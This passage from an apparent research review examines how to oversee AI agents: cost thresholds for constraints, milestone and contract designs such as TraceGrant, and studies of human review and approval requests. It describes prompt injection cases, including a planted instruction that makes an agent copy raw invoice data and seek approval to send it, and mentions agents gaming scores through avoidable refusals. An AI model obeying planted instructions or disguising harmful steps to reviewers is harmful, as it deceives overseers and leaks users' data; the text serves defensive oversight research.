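The threshold rises as the constraint costs more completed work. In this table, the constrained agent always commits 15 violations:

| Tasks the constrained agent completes | Completed tasks lost | Threshold cost of a violation |
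|---|---|---|
| 840 | 10 | 0.06 |
| 800 | 50 | 0.32 |
| 750 | 100 | 0.65 |
| 650 | 200 | 1.29 |
| 500 | 350 | 2.26 |

If the constraint doesn't reduce completed work, as with some of the monitored agents, the constrained agent is better no matter how much weight the overseer gives to completed work.

A third invented agent is free except for hard limits on a few serious actions. It completes 830 tasks and commits 40 violations. It does better than the free agent if one violation is as bad as losing more than 20/130 ≈ 0.15 tasks, and better than the fully constrained agent if one violation is as bad as losing fewer than 80/25 = 3.2 tasks. A few well-chosen limits can therefore be the best option across a wide range of judgments about how bad a violation is.

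It is better to do the calculation separately for each rule, because some violations matter far more than others. For example, a monitor that blocks 155 formatting errors may not be worth any lost work.

Kaptein and colleagues instead aim to complete as much work as possible while keeping the expected cost of violations within an acceptable limit. If the shop in the example tolerated at most 20 violations per 1,000 tasks, only the fully constrained agent would qualify, however many refunds the others completed. A limit like this suits duties that a company has no right to trade for extra work, such as obtaining a patient's consent.

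### Milestones and contracts

The simplest combined design puts hard limits on a few actions, leaves the rest to the agent, and checks the outcome at the end. Another design combines required milestones with forbidden events, as the benchmark ToolSandbox did in 2024. For the shop, the milestones could be a successful identity check, a refund for the item reported broken, and a confirmation. The forbidden events could be a refund before the check and a second refund for the same item. The agent may read the notes or look up the policy at any time. Run B fails because it has no identity check, and run D fails because it refunds the wrong item. Run C also fails unless the first milestone accepts a colleague's check.

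Milestones also give people natural points to check the work, so they can catch an error before the agent builds on it. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks.

A contract, in the software engineering sense, puts acceptable results and limits on conduct in one document. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes contracts that state what must be true before the agent acts, which outcomes are acceptable, what the agent must never do, and when it must stop for lack of evidence. Acceptable outcomes can include a justified refusal or a transfer to a human. The contract doesn't prescribe a sequence of tool calls.

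Song distinguishes a failed lookup from a negative answer. In one example, a customer asks whether a product review meets the site's guidelines, but the service that stores the guidelines is down. The agent must keep the review unpublished, say that it can't retrieve the guidelines, and pass the case to a person, even if the customer presses it for a guess.

Every run then falls into one of five classes:

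- a prohibited action
- an incorrect conclusion
- an avoidable refusal or transfer
- an appropriate refusal or transfer
- a correct resolution

Keeping these classes separate prevents a gain in one from hiding a loss in another. Song describes an update that raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but makes the agent 4% worse on a compliance rule. An overseer relying on an overall score would approve it. Counting avoidable refusals also stops an agent from passing by transferring every case. BABA-Bench's strict pass also requires both the outcomes and proper conduct, but it has no separate class for excessive caution. Song illustrates the method with worked examples and has not tested it in a controlled experiment.

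Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a contract in *TraceGrant*. Their system writes it from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. The contract lists what the agent may do, what it must do, which evidence can fill in missing details, and how to verify that the task is complete. Suppose the user asks the agent to find a project's owner and send that person a report. The contract permits one message and leaves the recipient to be filled in from a workspace search. Text in the search results can supply the address but can't add a second message or change the report. After the agent sends the message, TraceGrant checks what the tool actually did before letting the agent report success.

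No attack succeeded in 949 AgentDojo cases or in 400 cases from another benchmark, and agents under attack still completed 77% and 83% of the tasks. The guarantee holds only if the evidence is authentic. If an attacker changes the owner's address in the workspace itself, the agent may send the report to the attacker without violating the contract.

### What reviewers gain from seeing the path

A permitted path could make human review easier. A reviewer who knows the expected steps can focus on departures, and shouldn't have to approve steps that the rules already cover. No experiment seems to have tested this directly by giving people the same tasks to review with and without an enforced path. The closest evidence comes from studies of how to display an agent's run and how to ask for approval.

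Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, had 20 people review finished runs, either in the ordinary chat window or with an added graph of the agent's steps. People judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it. The graph helped most when the mistake was visible in the structure, such as two groups of articles with swapped destinations (5 of 6 correct with the graph, 1 of 6 without), and least when the agent had mistaken a fictional place for a European one (3 of 6 against 2 of 6). Every run in the study contained an error, so the results don't show whether the graph also leads people to reject good work.

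In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of summary of an agent's work on question-answering tasks, with 12 participants. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. In a later test with 12 people, an improved display helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error.

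The two studies are compatible if a picture of the path mainly reveals missing or misdirected steps. It doesn't expose a wrong fact inside a sensible-looking step, and the tidy sequence around that step may even reassure the reviewer. A permitted path probably has the same weakness, since an agent can follow every rule and still reach a wrong answer.

Approval requests raise a related problem, because the next step can look harmless when earlier steps make it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. When the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, the tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

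They asked 80 people to decide on 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe. Each row of the table covers 20 people:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next step | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
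| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to earlier steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More context made decisions safer but slower. Organising the same facts around the combined effect made decisions about five seconds faster than the log did, but the difference in unsafe approvals could be due to chance (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more).

The break-even formula applies to reviewers too. With the fuller display in the last row, people approved 7 fewer legitimate requests and 37 fewer unsafe ones than with the display in the first row. The fuller display is therefore better if approving an unsafe request is more than 7/37 = 0.19 times as bad as failing to approve a legitimate one. But unsafe requests are probably much rarer with real agents. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and the approval rates stayed the same, people using the fuller display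 would approve about 58 fewer legitimate requests and three fewer unsafe ones, which raises the threshold to about 19.

Standing rules can reduce the number of requests, as the simulated approvals for PRUDENTIA suggested. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied real people and found a smaller benefit and a drawback. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

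The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9. Five of the roughly seven requests avoided were for actions outside all four categories, which ran automatically whatever rules people chose. Total time, including setting the rules, fell from 142 to 129 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with rules also blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach.

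The rules themselves let through few of the unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan doesn't establish why they approved more than the other group did. The later recruits all joined the group with rules, so assignment wasn't fully random. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that people judge requests more carefully when they receive fewer of them.

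In principle, a permitted path should make it clearer who is to blame, though none of these studies measured whether it does. If the shop's agent pays an impostor after a successful identity check, the log points to the check and whoever designed it. If the agent paid without a check, the monitor failed. Song similarly uses a contract to separate failures to carry out a rule from situations that no rule covered. Approval can make responsibility less clear again, because the reviewer's name is on the decision even when the request left out the steps that made it harmful.
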